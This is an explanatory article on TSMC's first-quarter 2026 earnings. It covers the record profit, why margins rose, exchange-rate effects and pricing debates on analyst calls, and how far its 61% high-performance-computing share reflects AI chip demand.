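# TSMC's first-quarter 2026 results: record profit, AI chip demand and a raised outlook

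## What TSMC does and what it reported on 16 April 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest manufacturer of computer chips designed by other companies. It makes the processors in Apple's phones and the Nvidia chips that data centres use to train and run AI systems. On 16 April 2026, TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$1,134.10 billion (US$35.90 billion) for January to March. Net profit was NT$572.48 billion, its highest for any quarter and 58.3% more than a year earlier. On the same day, TSMC raised its revenue forecast for 2026, during a war in the Middle East that threatened to raise the prices of some of the chemicals and gases it uses.

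TSMC receives orders for AI hardware before the finished machines arrive in data centres, so its results interest many people who don't own its shares. Newspapers often use a few of the terms in its accounts imprecisely, which explains most of the small disagreements between the press reports of 16 April.

### The foundry business

Chip designers draw up a plan of the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and a factory, or "fab", builds that plan in silicon. Fabs are very expensive. TSMC spent US$11.10 billion on factories and equipment in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Many designers therefore own no fab and are called "fabless". A company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry. Intel and Samsung make their own chips and also manufacture chips for other companies.

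TSMC has worked only as a foundry since it opened in 1987. In its annual report for 2025, it presents this as a commitment never to compete with its customers, since it sells no chips under its own name. The commitment has commercial value because chip designers must give their complete plans to the manufacturer, and Apple, for example, has reason to hesitate before giving them to a rival phone maker. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers.

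The factory makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold from a few dozen large processors to thousands of small chips. Foundries count their output in wafers. The standard wafer is 12 inches (30 centimetres) across, and TSMC converts smaller ones into "12-inch equivalents" to get a single total. TSMC shipped 4.17 million of these in the first quarter, 28.1% more than a year earlier, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Some chips on every wafer are faulty, and the share that work, called the yield, largely determines whether a new process makes money.

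A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes are N7, N5, N3 and N2, also written as 7-nanometre, 5-nanometre and so on. The numbers are labels, and no part of an N3 chip has to measure three nanometres. TSMC counts its 4-nanometre process as part of the 5-nanometre family. A newer node gives the customer more transistors in the same area, along with more speed or lower power consumption. According to LSEG's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of TSMC's conference call on 16 April, chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that A14, a node due in 2028, would run 10% to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. He said it would also fit close to 20% more transistors in the same area.

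Old nodes stay in use for many years. In the first quarter, 3-nanometre chips brought in 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue, 5-nanometre chips 36% and 7-nanometre chips 13%. TSMC calls processes of 7 nanometres and below "advanced technologies", which together made up 74%. The rest came from older processes, going back as far as 250 nanometres. Some press reports gave these figures as shares of total sales, but wafer revenue is slightly narrower because it excludes services such as packaging. N2 had entered high-volume production at the end of 2025 but had no separate line in the first-quarter table. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) dates N2's first revenue to the second quarter.

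TSMC has competitors at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. Different companies' node labels are only loosely comparable, but this still suggests that TSMC does not need to be first to keep its customers. A company that needs millions of chips needs a factory that can produce them in volume at a good yield, and according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, Samsung must still improve the yield of its 2-nanometre process to win advanced orders. Switching is also slow, because engineers design a chip for one particular process and must redo much of the work for another. Even European AI chip start-ups, part of an effort to make Europe less dependent on foreign chips, told DIGITIMES (2026) in April that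 they still relied primarily on TSMC. Such dependence gives a supplier power over its customers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert that power more and more openly on its October earnings call.

TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. Counterpoint Research puts it at 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73% in the first and second, with Samsung next at 6.4%. TrendForce puts it slightly lower, at 72% for the first quarter and 72.5% for the second. TSMC prefers a much wider definition, "Foundry 2.0", which also includes packaging, testing, the making of masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and companies that manufacture their own designs, except memory makers. By that definition, TSMC's share was 40% in 2025. The narrower figure is more useful for a chip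 designer without a factory. It probably understates AI companies' dependence on TSMC, because it combines the newest nodes with older ones on which TSMC has many more rivals.

### How the company reports

TSMC publishes its revenue every month and its full results every quarter. Companies listed in Taiwan announce their sales on the 10th of each month, as the Korean reporter 박 (2026) explains in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. On 10 April, TSMC (2026) announced revenue of NT$415.19 billion for March and the total for the whole quarter. The monthly announcements are unaudited and don't include costs or profit. Growth also varies widely from month to month, so a single month is poor evidence of a trend. Compared with the same month of 2025, revenue grew 36.8% in January, 22.2% in February, 45.2% in March and 17.5% in April, according to TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026).

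TSMC publishes its quarterly accounts about two weeks after the quarter ends. It issues a short release and a longer management report, and then Wei and the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, take questions from analysts on a call. The revenue had already been public for six days, so the new information on 16 April was the profit, the margins and the forecasts.

Each figure comes with two comparisons, a sequential one with the previous quarter and a yearly one with the same quarter a year earlier. The sequential comparison is more current, but seasonal changes distort it. TrendForce describes the first quarter as typically weaker, and TSMC's smartphone revenue fell 11% from the fourth quarter of 2025. The yearly comparison removes this seasonal effect. Profit rose 58.3% from a year earlier and 13.2% from the previous quarter.

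Exchange rates affect both comparisons. TSMC keeps its accounts in New Taiwan dollars (NT$), but it forecasts revenue in US dollars, and 76% of its first-quarter revenue came from customers based in North America. Over the year, revenue grew by 35.1% in New Taiwan dollars and 40.6% in US dollars. A US dollar was worth an average of NT$32.88 in the first quarter of 2025 and NT$31.59 a year later, 3.9% less, so each US dollar of sales converted to fewer New Taiwan dollars (1.406 × 0.961 = 1.351). From the fourth quarter to the first, the US dollar strengthened, and revenue grew by 8.4% in New Taiwan dollars and 6.4% in US dollars. Chiang and Forster (2026) wrote in the AFP article *AI demand drives chipmaker TSMC's net profit to fresh record* that a weaker Taiwanese dollar had boosted revenue. That is true of the quarterly comparison, but their article gives only yearly growth rates, and the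 Taiwanese dollar strengthened over the year. The US-dollar figure is a better measure of demand for chips.

Whether TSMC beat its own forecast of US$34.6 billion to US$35.8 billion depended on the exchange rate used. Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder (2026) on 10 April, converted the quarter's revenue to US$35.71 billion, at about NT$31.76 to the dollar, and called it in line with the forecast. At the quarter's average rate, revenue was US$35.90 billion. TVBS News' *TSMC Posts Record Q1 2026 Revenue as AI Chip Demand Rises* (2026) described revenue as "comfortably above" the forecast, but even at the average rate it was only 0.3% above the top of the range.

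### From revenue to profit

Revenue is the value of what a company sold in the period, before subtracting any costs. A margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting certain costs, and the three margins TSMC publishes differ in which costs are subtracted.

TSMC's cost of making its products was NT$382.80 billion in the first quarter. This covers materials, power, factory staff and depreciation, which spreads the price of a machine over the years it is used. Subtracting this cost from revenue leaves a gross profit of NT$751.30 billion. The gross margin, which is gross profit divided by revenue, was 66.2%.

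TSMC also spent NT$67.76 billion on research and development and NT$26.25 billion on sales and administration, which are not costs of making any particular wafer. After these costs and a small gain from other operating items, it had an operating profit of NT$658.97 billion, an operating margin of 58.1%. It earned another NT$28.83 billion outside its ordinary business, nearly all of it interest on its large cash holdings, and set aside NT$115.00 billion for income tax. That left a net profit of NT$572.48 billion for shareholders, a net margin of 50.5%.

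Of every NT$100 that customers paid, TSMC spent about NT$34 on making the chips, NT$6 on research, NT$2 on sales and administration, and NT$10 on tax. Interest and other gains added nearly NT$3, and about half of the NT$100 remained as profit.

| | Q1 2026 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (NT$ billion) | 1,134.10 | 1,046.09 | 839.25 |
| Revenue (US$ billion) | 35.90 | 33.73 | 25.53 |
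| Gross profit (NT$ billion) | 751.30 | 651.99 | 493.40 |
| Gross margin | 66.2% | 62.3% | 58.8% |
| Operating profit (NT$ billion) | 658.97 | 564.90 | 407.08 |
| Operating margin | 58.1% | 54.0% | 48.5% |
| Net profit (NT$ billion) | 572.48 | 505.74 | 361.56 |
| Net margin | 50.5% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| Earnings per share (NT$) | 22.08 | 19.50 | 13.94 |

All three margins rose on both comparisons. TSMC attributed the latest rise in gross margin mainly to lower costs, greater use of factory capacity and the exchange rate.

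Earnings per share are net profit divided by the number of shares, about 25.9 billion for TSMC. The company also reports earnings of US$3.49 per American depositary receipt, a certificate that trades in New York and represents five ordinary shares. *Fresh demand for AI pushed world's largest chipmaker TSMC's profit up* (Katanich, 2026) gives the US$3.49 as earnings "per share", but an ordinary share earned about US$0.70.

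### The profit against the record and the estimates

TSMC's profit beat the previous record, NT$505.74 billion in the quarter before, by almost NT$67 billion. Katanich counts four record quarters in a row. TrendForce's *TSMC 1Q26 Net Income Soars 58% YoY to NT$572.5B Record* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting a different streak, nine quarters in which profit was higher than a year earlier. TSMC soon surpassed the first-quarter record, with a third-quarter profit of NT$763.06 billion, as 박 reported in October.

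Investors had expected a record profit, so they compared the result with analysts' forecasts. A consensus estimate is an average of these forecasts, and it depends on which analysts are included and how their forecasts are weighted. The financial-data company LSEG gives more weight to analysts who have been more consistently accurate. Its estimate was NT$543.3 billion, which Reuters cited in The Star's *TSMC Q1 profit jumps 58% to record, beats expectations* (2026). A Bloomberg survey gave NT$540.2 billion. TSMC's profit exceeded the first estimate by 5.4% and the second by 6.0%. A Zacks Investment Research survey of seven analysts, which Katanich quotes, forecast earnings of US$3.31 per depositary receipt. The actual figure was US$3.49, about 5% higher.

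The analysts' revenue forecast was much closer. LSEG's estimate was NT$1,125 billion, and TSMC exceeded it by only 0.8%. LSEG's profit and revenue estimates together imply a net margin of 48.3%, the same as TSMC's in the previous quarter. TSMC beat the profit estimate mainly because it kept more of its revenue as profit than analysts expected. Its gross margin also exceeded the company's own forecast of 63% to 65%.

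News reports give different dollar figures for the same profit because TSMC's release converts revenue into US dollars but leaves net profit in local currency, so each newsroom did its own conversion. Chiang and Forster give US$18 billion, Katanich US$18.11 billion and Reuters US$18.2 billion, while Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC Q1 net profit hits record high*, give US$18.15 billion. Reuters states its rate, NT$31.518 to the dollar, which gives US$18.16 billion before rounding. The figures from Katanich and from Chang and Huang imply rates of about NT$31.61 and NT$31.54. None of these is an error, but the average rate for the quarter, NT$31.59, gives US$18.12 billion, which is consistent with how TSMC converted its revenue. Converted the same way, the profit a year earlier was about US$11.0 billion, so the rise was about 65% in US dollars, compared with 58% in local currency.

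## Why profit grew faster than revenue

In the first quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was 35.1% higher than a year earlier, and its net profit was 58.3% higher. Profit grew faster mostly because TSMC shipped 28.1% more wafers while its largest fixed cost, the depreciation of its machines, fell.

### Where the extra revenue went

The figures below are in NT$ billions and come from TSMC's management report, except the small share of profit belonging to outside investors in its subsidiaries, which comes from TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026*.

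| | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 839.25 | 1,134.10 | +294.85 | 35.1% |
| Cost of making the products | 345.85 | 382.80 | +36.95 | 10.7% |
| **Gross profit** | 493.40 | 751.30 | +257.90 | 52.3% |
| Research, sales and administration | 85.19 | 94.01 | +8.82 | 10.4% |
| Other operating items | −1.13 | 1.68 | +2.81 | |
| **Operating profit** | 407.08 | 658.97 | +251.89 | 61.9% |
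| Interest and other gains | 23.82 | 28.83 | +5.01 | 21.0% |
| Income tax | 70.17 | 115.00 | +44.83 | 63.9% |
| Outside investors' share | −0.83 | 0.32 | +1.15 | |
| **Net profit for shareholders** | 361.56 | 572.48 | +210.92 | 58.3% |

TSMC's revenue rose by NT$294.85 billion from a year earlier, while the cost of making its products rose by only NT$36.95 billion. About 87% of the extra revenue therefore became gross profit. Because that share was higher than TSMC's 58.8% gross margin in the first quarter of 2025, the overall margin rose to 66.2%.

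Operating costs rose by 10.4%, more slowly than revenue, so they fell from 10.2% of revenue to 8.3%. Research spending grew by about 20%, but sales and administration cost 8% less than a year earlier. When some costs grow more slowly than revenue, profit grows faster than revenue, an effect called operating leverage. When revenue falls, profit falls faster because the same costs remain.

Net profit grew slightly more slowly than operating profit because interest and other gains rose less and the tax rate increased from 16.3% to 16.8%. As a share of revenue, the increase in tax almost offset the fall in research and administrative costs. Net margin and gross margin both rose by 7.4 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement in net margin came from the higher gross margin.

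Net profit is revenue multiplied by the net margin, so the growth in profit is the growth in one multiplied by the growth in the other:

1.351 × (50.5 ÷ 43.1) = 1.351 × 1.172 = 1.583

If the margin had stayed at 43.1%, profit would have grown by 35.1%, to about NT$489 billion. The wider margin added another NT$84 billion, or 40% of the total increase.

### The cost of a wafer

TSMC shipped 3.26 million wafers in the first quarter of 2025 and 4.17 million a year later. Dividing the figures in its accounts by these totals gives a rough idea of what changed inside the factories.

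| NT$ per 12-inch-equivalent wafer | Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 257,500 | 271,700 | +5.5% |
| Cost of making the products | 106,100 | 91,700 | −13.6% |
| – depreciation | 53,100 | 39,100 | −26.3% |
| – all other costs | 53,000 | 52,600 | −0.9% |
| Gross profit | 151,400 | 180,000 | +18.9% |

The split between depreciation and other costs is approximate because it treats all of the company's depreciation as a manufacturing cost, although some of it belongs to laboratories and offices. Even so, nearly all of the saving per wafer clearly came from depreciation. Spending on materials, power and labour rose almost exactly in line with output, so these cost about the same per wafer as before.

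Total depreciation fell from NT$173.0 billion to NT$163.3 billion, even though the book value of TSMC's property and equipment grew by 16%. Depreciation on a machine ends after a fixed number of years, even if the machine is still in use. A machine in an unfinished factory adds to the company's assets, but its depreciation starts only when it is ready for use. Early in 2026, the depreciation that had ended on old equipment evidently exceeded the depreciation that had begun on new equipment.

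Depreciation per wafer fell mainly because TSMC made more wafers. Even if total depreciation had stayed at NT$173.0 billion, the larger output would have cut depreciation per wafer to about NT$41,400. The decline in total depreciation cut it by only another NT$2,300.

Utilisation, the share of a factory's capacity in use, strongly affects a foundry's profit because an idle machine costs as much in depreciation as a busy one. Making an extra wafer on a machine with spare capacity adds only the cost of materials, power and some labour, so most of the wafer's price becomes profit. TSMC said utilisation had risen but did not give the rate, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of higher productivity.

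TSMC also gets more wafers from machines already in use by converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production and having factories for different nodes take on some of each other's work. In the transcript of its January call, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said AI applications in TSMC's own fabs helped too, and described a productivity gain of 1% or 2% as "free to TSMC".

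### Product mix and prices

Revenue per wafer rose by 5.5% in New Taiwan dollars and by about 10% in US dollars, from roughly US$7,830 to US$8,600. This figure includes revenue from packaging and other services, so it rises as packaging grows, even if wafer prices don't change. Huang said in January that advanced packaging made up slightly over 10% of revenue in 2025, up from about 8% in 2024, and would reach a low-teens percentage in 2026.

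A shift towards newer, more expensive nodes has the same effect, but the shift was small this time. Advanced technologies made up 73% of wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 74% a year later. The share from 3-nanometre chips rose from 22% to 25%. This increase probably lowered the gross margin slightly, because TSMC did not expect these chips to reach the company's average margin until the second half of 2026.

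The effect of prices on profit is harder to isolate. On the January call Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% in each of the past two years, partly because of the shift to newer nodes, and asked whether this was now normal. Huang replied that each new node brings a higher price, but that in recent years the benefit to profit had been "just enough" to cover inflation in tools, materials and labour. He credited the higher margins to utilisation, productivity and the flexible use of capacity.

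The first-quarter figures broadly support Huang's claim. If revenue per wafer had not risen, the lower cost per wafer would still have lifted the gross margin from 58.8% to about 64.4%, or about 5.6 of the 7.4 points it gained. But his claim is about prices alone, and TSMC doesn't publish prices. Revenue per wafer rose while costs other than depreciation stayed flat, so higher prices may also have contributed to the higher margin.

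### The exchange rate and the earthquake

TSMC attributed the 3.9-point rise in its gross margin from the fourth quarter of 2025 to lower costs, higher utilisation and the exchange rate. Over the year, however, the exchange rate was unfavourable to TSMC.

TSMC earns most of its revenue in US dollars and pays many of its costs in New Taiwan dollars, so a stronger US dollar raises its margin. The average exchange rate rose from NT$31.01 per US dollar in the fourth quarter to NT$31.59 in the first, which helped the margin. But at the year-earlier rate of NT$32.88, the first quarter's revenue of US$35.90 billion would have been worth about NT$1,180 billion, NT$46 billion more than TSMC reported.

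The exchange rate explains little of the change in margin since the fourth quarter or over the year. If all of TSMC's revenue were in US dollars and all its costs in New Taiwan dollars, the exchange rate would have added about 0.6 percentage points to the margin since the fourth quarter and subtracted about 1.3 points over the year. The true effects are smaller because TSMC also has costs in US dollars.

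The exchange rate mattered more in the second quarter of 2025, when the New Taiwan dollar strengthened sharply. TSMC (2025) reported that revenue grew 17.8% from the previous quarter in US dollars but only 11.3% in local currency. Its gross margin fell by 0.2 percentage points, which Huang blamed mainly on the exchange rate and the cost of overseas factories.

An earthquake in southern Taiwan on 21 January 2025 also made the 2026 results look slightly better by comparison. TSMC had to scrap some unfinished wafers, and in February 2025 it estimated its losses at about NT$5.3 billion after insurance. Without that loss, the gross margin in the first quarter of 2025 would have been at most 59.4% instead of 58.8%, and profit would have risen about 56% over the following year instead of 58.3%.

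### What could lower the margin

The 66.2% gross margin was 1.2 points above the top of TSMC's forecast. The exchange rate was almost exactly what the company had assumed, and Huang attributed the extra margin to utilisation and cost savings. According to LSEG's transcript of the April call, he also said that the costs of starting 2-nanometre production and of factories abroad would work against the margin later in the year, as could a rise in the prices of chemicals and gases because of the war.

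A new node lowers the average margin at first, an effect TSMC calls dilution, because depreciation on its factory begins while output is low and engineers are still improving the yield. The equipment is also getting more expensive. Huang said in January that 2-nanometre capacity costs "substantially" more to build than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity, and that A14 will cost more still.

In January and April, Huang expected the 2-nanometre node to take 2 to 3 points off the gross margin for the whole of 2026, starting in the second half. In July, he put the effect at 3 to 4 points for the second half (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Because the July figure covers only six months, it is not a worse forecast than the earlier one. Based on TSMC's results and forecasts so far, the second half should bring in about 57% of the year's revenue, so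 losing 3 to 4 points in those months equals roughly 2 points over the full year, at or slightly below the bottom of the earlier range.

Overseas factories have a more lasting effect on the gross margin, which TSMC expects them to lower by 2 to 3 percentage points in the first years of the expansion and by 3 to 4 points later. Wei said in January that the defect density in Arizona was almost equal to that in Taiwan, so poor yields don't seem to explain the lower margin there. He expects a larger group of factories on the site to reduce costs. In April, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked how confident TSMC was that American wafers would match the economics of Taiwanese ones. Wei spoke of improving the cost structure but gave no figure.

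Depreciation will also stop helping profit. In January, Huang forecast that it would rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of the 2-nanometre node. It was lower in the first quarter than a year earlier, so the whole increase would have to come in the remaining three quarters. Depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent for assets such as software and licences) totalled NT$175 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and NT$162 billion in the fourth. If the second and third quarters were within that range, the charge would have to average roughly NT$200 billion to NT$220 billion for the rest of 2026, compared with NT$165 billion in the first quarter.

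This investment is already holding down TSMC's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after spending on property and equipment. The company spent NT$351 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter, more than twice the depreciation it charged against profit. Free cash flow was NT$348 billion, only 18% more than a year earlier. A rise in unpaid customer bills and other working capital also held it down.

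Older nodes, by contrast, can raise margins once their equipment is fully depreciated. TSMC began 3-nanometre production in late 2022, and Haas Liu of Bank of America pointed out in April that the company would finish depreciating some of the equipment by 2027. Huang declined to forecast the resulting margin but said that on earlier nodes it had generally been "very high" from that point. If customers keep ordering 3-nanometre chips for as long as TSMC expects, those profits will cover part of the cost of starting newer nodes.

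### The second and third quarters

The margin has held up so far. It rose to 67.7% in the second quarter, just above the forecast range of 65.5% to 67.5%, and fell to 66.4% in the third, within the forecast range of 65% to 67%.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 66.2% | 67.7% | 66.4% |
| Operating margin | 58.1% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Net margin | 50.5% | 55.6% | 51.1% |
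| Net margin without Vanguard gain | 50.5% | about 51% | 51.1% |
| Net profit (NT$ billion) | 572.48 | 706.56 | 763.06 |
| Yearly profit growth, NT$ | 58% | 77% | 69% |
| The same without Vanguard gain | 58% | about 63% | 69% |
| The same, in US$ | 65% | about 60% | 58% |

TSMC (2026) reported that second-quarter profit rose 77.4% from a year earlier while revenue rose 36.0%, but part of that profit did not come from making chips. It included a gain of NT$63 billion from selling some shares in Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, and revaluing others at the market price. The gain accounted for NT$2.24 of the NT$27.25 in earnings per share. Without it, earnings per share would have been NT$25.01, about 63% more than a year earlier. That is close to the 65.4% rise in operating profit, which excludes the gain (TSMC, 2026).

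Without the Vanguard gain, net profit grew by almost 18% between the second and third quarters, about as fast as revenue (17.6%), and the net margin stayed at about 51%. With the gain included, net profit rose by only 8.0%, which makes profitability appear to have fallen sharply.

The gross margin fell by 1.3 points, which both Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) and AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call, attribute to the 2-nanometre node. 박 reports that the node's share of wafer revenue had grown from 3% to 8%. In July, the midpoint of Huang's forecast was a fall of 1.7 points. If the new node lowered the gross margin by the 3 to 4 points he predicted, the rest of the business earned a gross margin of about 70%.

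Exchange rates had turned in TSMC's favour by the third quarter, when revenue rose 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars. In *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, Nordqvist (2026) attributes the difference to currency movements. The year-earlier figures from TSMC (2025) imply an average rate of about NT$29.9 to the US dollar, compared with NT$32.0 in 2026. Excluding the Vanguard gain, year-on-year profit growth rose each quarter in New Taiwan dollars, from 58% to 63% to 69%, but fell in US dollars, from 65% to 60% to 58%. Profit still grew much faster than revenue, but its apparent acceleration in 2026 came from exchange rates.

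### The long-term target and the case for higher prices

TSMC's long-term target is a gross margin of "56% and higher through the cycle", meaning in bad years as well as good ones. In January, it raised this target from 53%. At a 56% margin, first-quarter gross profit would have been NT$116 billion lower, and operating profit about 18% lower.

The planned dilution alone would not bring the gross margin down to TSMC's target, but a fall in orders could once depreciation has risen. If TSMC had sold 20% fewer wafers in the first quarter at the same prices, and all costs except depreciation had fallen in proportion, its gross margin would have been about 63%. If depreciation had also been NT$210 billion, as the company's forecast implies for later quarters, the margin would have been between 57% and 58%. The target therefore looks like a cautious minimum for a downturn and is a poor guide to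 what TSMC expects to earn while its factories are full.

Several analysts have asked whether TSMC charges too little. In April, Fontanelli noted that other suppliers of AI hardware were earning exceptional returns and asked whether this changed how TSMC thought about its own margins. Huang answered that long-term planning was continuous and the company would announce any change. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs then asked whether TSMC's current profitability fully reflected its value. Wei said TSMC knew its position but viewed its customers as partners, and added, "we don't change our pricing dramatically".

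In July, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan raised the question again, pointing out that makers of memory chips, which had become scarce, had overtaken TSMC as the most profitable chip manufacturers. Wei said he was "really jealous" of one memory company's gross margin of 86%, but that customers could not survive if TSMC suddenly multiplied its prices by four or five.

Nobody on the call had proposed such an extreme price increase, so few customers would face that choice. Even a much smaller one would benefit shareholders substantially. With costs and orders unchanged, each 1% increase in first-quarter prices would have added about NT$11 billion, or 1.7%, to operating profit. TSMC had more orders than it could fill, so it could probably have charged more without leaving machines idle.

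The argument for restraint on prices is a long-term one. By TSMC's account, customers now work with it at least two to three years before production, and they can't easily move a finished design to another foundry. They would struggle to avoid a sudden price increase at first, but it would give them a strong reason to develop their next chips with Samsung or Intel. TSMC is also building factories that will need orders long after the present shortage. In January, Huang described the pricing policy as "strategic, not opportunistic", which leaves room for steady increases, including a higher price for each new node.

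## What the 61% for high-performance computing measures

High-performance computing (HPC) brought in 61% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, a record share according to the data company MacroMicro. That figure is much larger than AI's share of TSMC's business, because HPC also includes chips for laptops, tablets and game consoles. TSMC has a narrower category for AI chips, called AI accelerators, which made up about a third of HPC revenue in 2025.

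### HPC, AI accelerators and advanced nodes

TSMC sorts its revenue by the kind of product a chip goes into, using five categories it calls platforms and a small remainder. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC lists PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations (the fixed radio equipment of mobile networks) under high-performance computing (HPC). The chips in this category include AI accelerators, central processors for PCs and servers, graphics chips for games, and high-speed network chips. The other four platforms are smartphones, the "Internet of Things" (connected devices such as smartwatches and household appliances), cars, and consumer electronics such as televisions.

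TSMC breaks down its revenue by these categories, but not its profit. In its 2025 accounts, it treats the foundry business as a single operating segment, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the record profit came from HPC, let alone from AI.

On the April call, Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, again defined AI accelerators as the graphics processors (GPUs), custom AI chips and high-bandwidth memory controllers that customers use in data centres to train or run AI models. TSMC said in January that accelerators had brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, compared with 58% for HPC as a whole. If "high-teens" means 17% to 19%, accelerators made up 29% to 33% of HPC revenue, or roughly US$22 billion of US$71 billion. Other chips brought in nearly US$50 billion.

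TSMC did not disclose what share of its first-quarter 2026 revenue came from accelerators. If they made up the same fraction of HPC revenue as in 2025, they brought in 18% to 20% of the quarter's revenue, or about US$7 billion.

Advanced technologies, which made up 74% of wafer revenue, are defined by how TSMC makes a chip, not by what the customer uses it for. DIGITIMES wrote that the 74% reflected sustained demand for AI and high-performance computing (HPC), but that quarter HPC rose from 55% to 61% of revenue while advanced technologies fell from 77% to 74% of wafer revenue. The share from 3-nanometre chips also fell, from 28% to 25%.

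Phones probably explain the difference. The best phone processors use the newest nodes, so advanced technologies lose share when phone makers order less. The German technology site heise, in *Chip manufacturing*, names Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek as presumably the largest 3-nanometre customers, and all but Intel are major designers of phone processors.

Also, the 74% is a share of wafer revenue, while the 61% is a share of total revenue. Wafers bring in only about 85% of TSMC's revenue, by heise's calculation, so advanced wafers made up about 63% of the total in the first quarter. That is close to the HPC share only by coincidence, since many of those wafers carry phone chips.

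### Chips that are hard to classify

The table applies TSMC's definitions to some individual chips.

| Chip | TSMC's category | AI accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU in an AI data centre | HPC | Yes |
| Custom AI chip in a data centre | HPC | Yes |
| Base die for high-bandwidth memory | HPC | Yes |
| Central processor in an AI server | HPC | No |
| Network chip in an AI data centre | HPC | No |
| Graphics chip for games | HPC | No |
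| Phone processor with AI features | Smartphone | No |
| Chip in AI glasses | Internet of Things | No |
| Driver-assistance chip | Automotive | No |

The central processor (CPU) is the most important of the difficult cases. An AI server needs CPUs to run ordinary software and to direct the work of its accelerators. CPUs matter more for "agentic" AI, in which a model carries out a task in many steps and uses other programs. On the April call, Charles Shi of the investment bank Needham asked whether TSMC would start to count data-centre CPUs as AI revenue and recalculate its earlier figures. According to LSEG's transcript, Wei agreed that CPUs were becoming more important, but said "we are not able to differentiate" ordinary server CPUs from those in AI servers. TSMC would therefore continue to leave CPUs out of AI revenue, though it might reconsider "someday later". The company corrected the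 wording of this answer after the call, so it was more than an offhand remark.

Wei didn't explain why TSMC can't tell them apart, but the likely reason is that server CPUs are general-purpose chips. A designer such as AMD can sell the same model for a company's email servers and for an AI data centre, and TSMC doesn't need to know which. It is much easier to tell what a data-centre GPU will be used for.

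The omission has become more important since April. In July, TSMC described a "resurgence" of CPUs in AI data centres, which created demand "in addition to AI accelerators". Wei also said TSMC was working with customers to divide its wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other AI processors. If AI data centres use more CPUs for each accelerator, the accelerator figure will cover a shrinking share of what they buy from TSMC.

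High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor. Memory companies make the chips in the stack, but the bottom layer, the base die, controls the flow of data and is closer to an ordinary processor. Wei said in April that customers use TSMC's 3-nanometre process for some of these base dies. TSMC counts them as AI accelerators, although they do little of the computing, because almost all high-bandwidth memory goes into AI hardware. It excludes server CPUs, which do far more computing, because they have too many other uses.

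Network chips, which connect thousands of accelerators so they can work on one model, count only as HPC. In *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese text of the October earnings call, Wei names CPUs and network chips as sources of AI demand in addition to accelerators.

AI also runs on phones, glasses and cars, but HPC excludes revenue from the chips in those devices. TSMC's annual report says that running AI on the phone itself requires faster chips and encourages phone makers to move to newer nodes. Some of the growth in smartphone revenue may therefore come from AI, but that share can't be isolated because a phone processor also does many other things.

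TSMC's two published shares put AI in data centres somewhere between the high teens and 58% of its 2025 revenue. The lower figure covers only accelerators and leaves out CPUs and network chips, while the higher one covers all of HPC, including PCs and game consoles. TSMC has published nothing that would narrow this range much.

### What changed in the first quarter

TSMC publishes shares of revenue but not dollar amounts, so the amounts below are those shares multiplied by total revenue. They could be off by up to about US$0.2 billion because TSMC rounds each share to the nearest whole percent.

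| | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC, share of revenue | 59% | 55% | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphone, share of revenue | 28% | 32% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| HPC revenue (US$ billion) | 15.1 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 31.8 |
| Smartphone revenue (US$ billion) | 7.1 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Advanced technologies, share of wafer revenue | 73% | 77% | 74% | 77% | 79% |

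HPC revenue grew by about 45% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but its share of total revenue rose by only two points because the rest of the business grew by about 34%. Smartphone revenue rose by about 31%. HPC accounted for about two-thirds of the US$10.4 billion increase in quarterly revenue, and smartphones for about a fifth. TSMC reported similar HPC growth, 48%, for 2025 as a whole.

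The growth in phones is surprising, because TSMC predicted in its annual report that the smartphone market would shrink in 2026 as memory became scarce and expensive. On the April call, Wei said memory prices had weakened the markets for PCs and phones, but expensive phones were still doing better, "and this is to TSMC's advantage". TSMC makes the processors for many of these phones, so it can sell more processors even when total phone sales fall.

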